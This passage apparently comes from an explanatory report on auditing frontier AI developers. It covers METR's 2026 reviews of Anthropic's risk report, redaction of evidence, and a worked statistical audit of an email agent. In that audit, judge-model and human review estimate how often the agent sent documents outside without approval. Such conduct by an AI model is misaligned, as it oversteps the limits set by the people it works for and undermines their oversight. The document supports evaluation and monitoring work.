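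In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

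A method that would probably have missed a high risk provides little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that the risk is low. If the method gives the result "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high, that result raises the reader's confidence only to 86 percent. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

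Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People with access to only the public version still can't examine them.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or veto its publication. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions. The veto still matters to readers because Anthropic might have blocked a more critical review.

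By then the terms had begun to change. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees would have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish without approval, with limited redactions for things such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

METR published two further assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence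 METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. This gap is serious because METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that he agreed with many of the conclusions, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much".

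Other auditors could easily copy some of METR's practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of an earlier review, with an appendix on the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report under review.

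### A model statement for the email audit

An auditor could report the email audit in less than a page. The statement below uses the counts from the worked example and adds invented figures for disagreements between readers.

> The agent may not send a document to an outside address unless a person has approved it first, and the auditors treated any document that the agent changed after approval as unapproved. The company scheduled 10,000 test runs and supplied 10,000 transcripts. A judge model examined all the transcripts, passing 9,400, failing 100 and leaving 500 undecided. People read 500 of them: all 100 fails, 300 passes and 100 undecided runs. The auditors drew the passes and undecided runs at random, with an equal chance for every run in each group. They fixed the sample sizes in advance and drew no other samples. Nobody read the other 9,100 passes or the other 400 undecided runs.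 Two people read each selected transcript separately, without seeing the judge model's verdict. They disagreed about one pass and five undecided runs, and a third reader judged the pass to be clean and three of the five undecided runs to be violations. In the end, the auditors counted 100 violations among the fails, 10 among the undecided runs and none among the passes. From these counts, they estimate that there were 150 violations in all 10,000 runs (1.5 percent). With 95 percent confidence, there were at most 303 (3.0 percent), if the final judgements on the transcripts read were correct. If all six disputed runs were violations, the limit would be 373 (3.7 percent). These figures apply to the recorded runs and not to customers' use of the agent.

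The limit would rise by 70 violations, and the disputed pass accounts for 58 of them. Each pass that people read represents about 31 passes, while each undecided run represents five. If a report gave only the rate of disagreement, 6 in 500, readers would not see how much the limit depends on that one transcript.

Readers may also be unable to settle a run, for example because its approval log is missing. The auditors should then count it as a violation when calculating the upper limit, and they should report the number of such runs. If five of the 90 undecided runs judged clean had been impossible to settle, the limit would have risen from 303 to 333.

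The company's conclusion depends on the violation rate it will accept. At a limit of 5 percent, the audit supports a pass, even if all six disputed runs were violations. At 1 percent, the agent fails because the 110 confirmed violations already exceed the 100 allowed. At 2 percent, the result is inconclusive because the best estimate is below the limit but the upper bound is above it.

If the company had refused to let anyone read the passes, auditors following the accountants' rule on client-imposed restrictions would normally have given no opinion on the agent as a whole.
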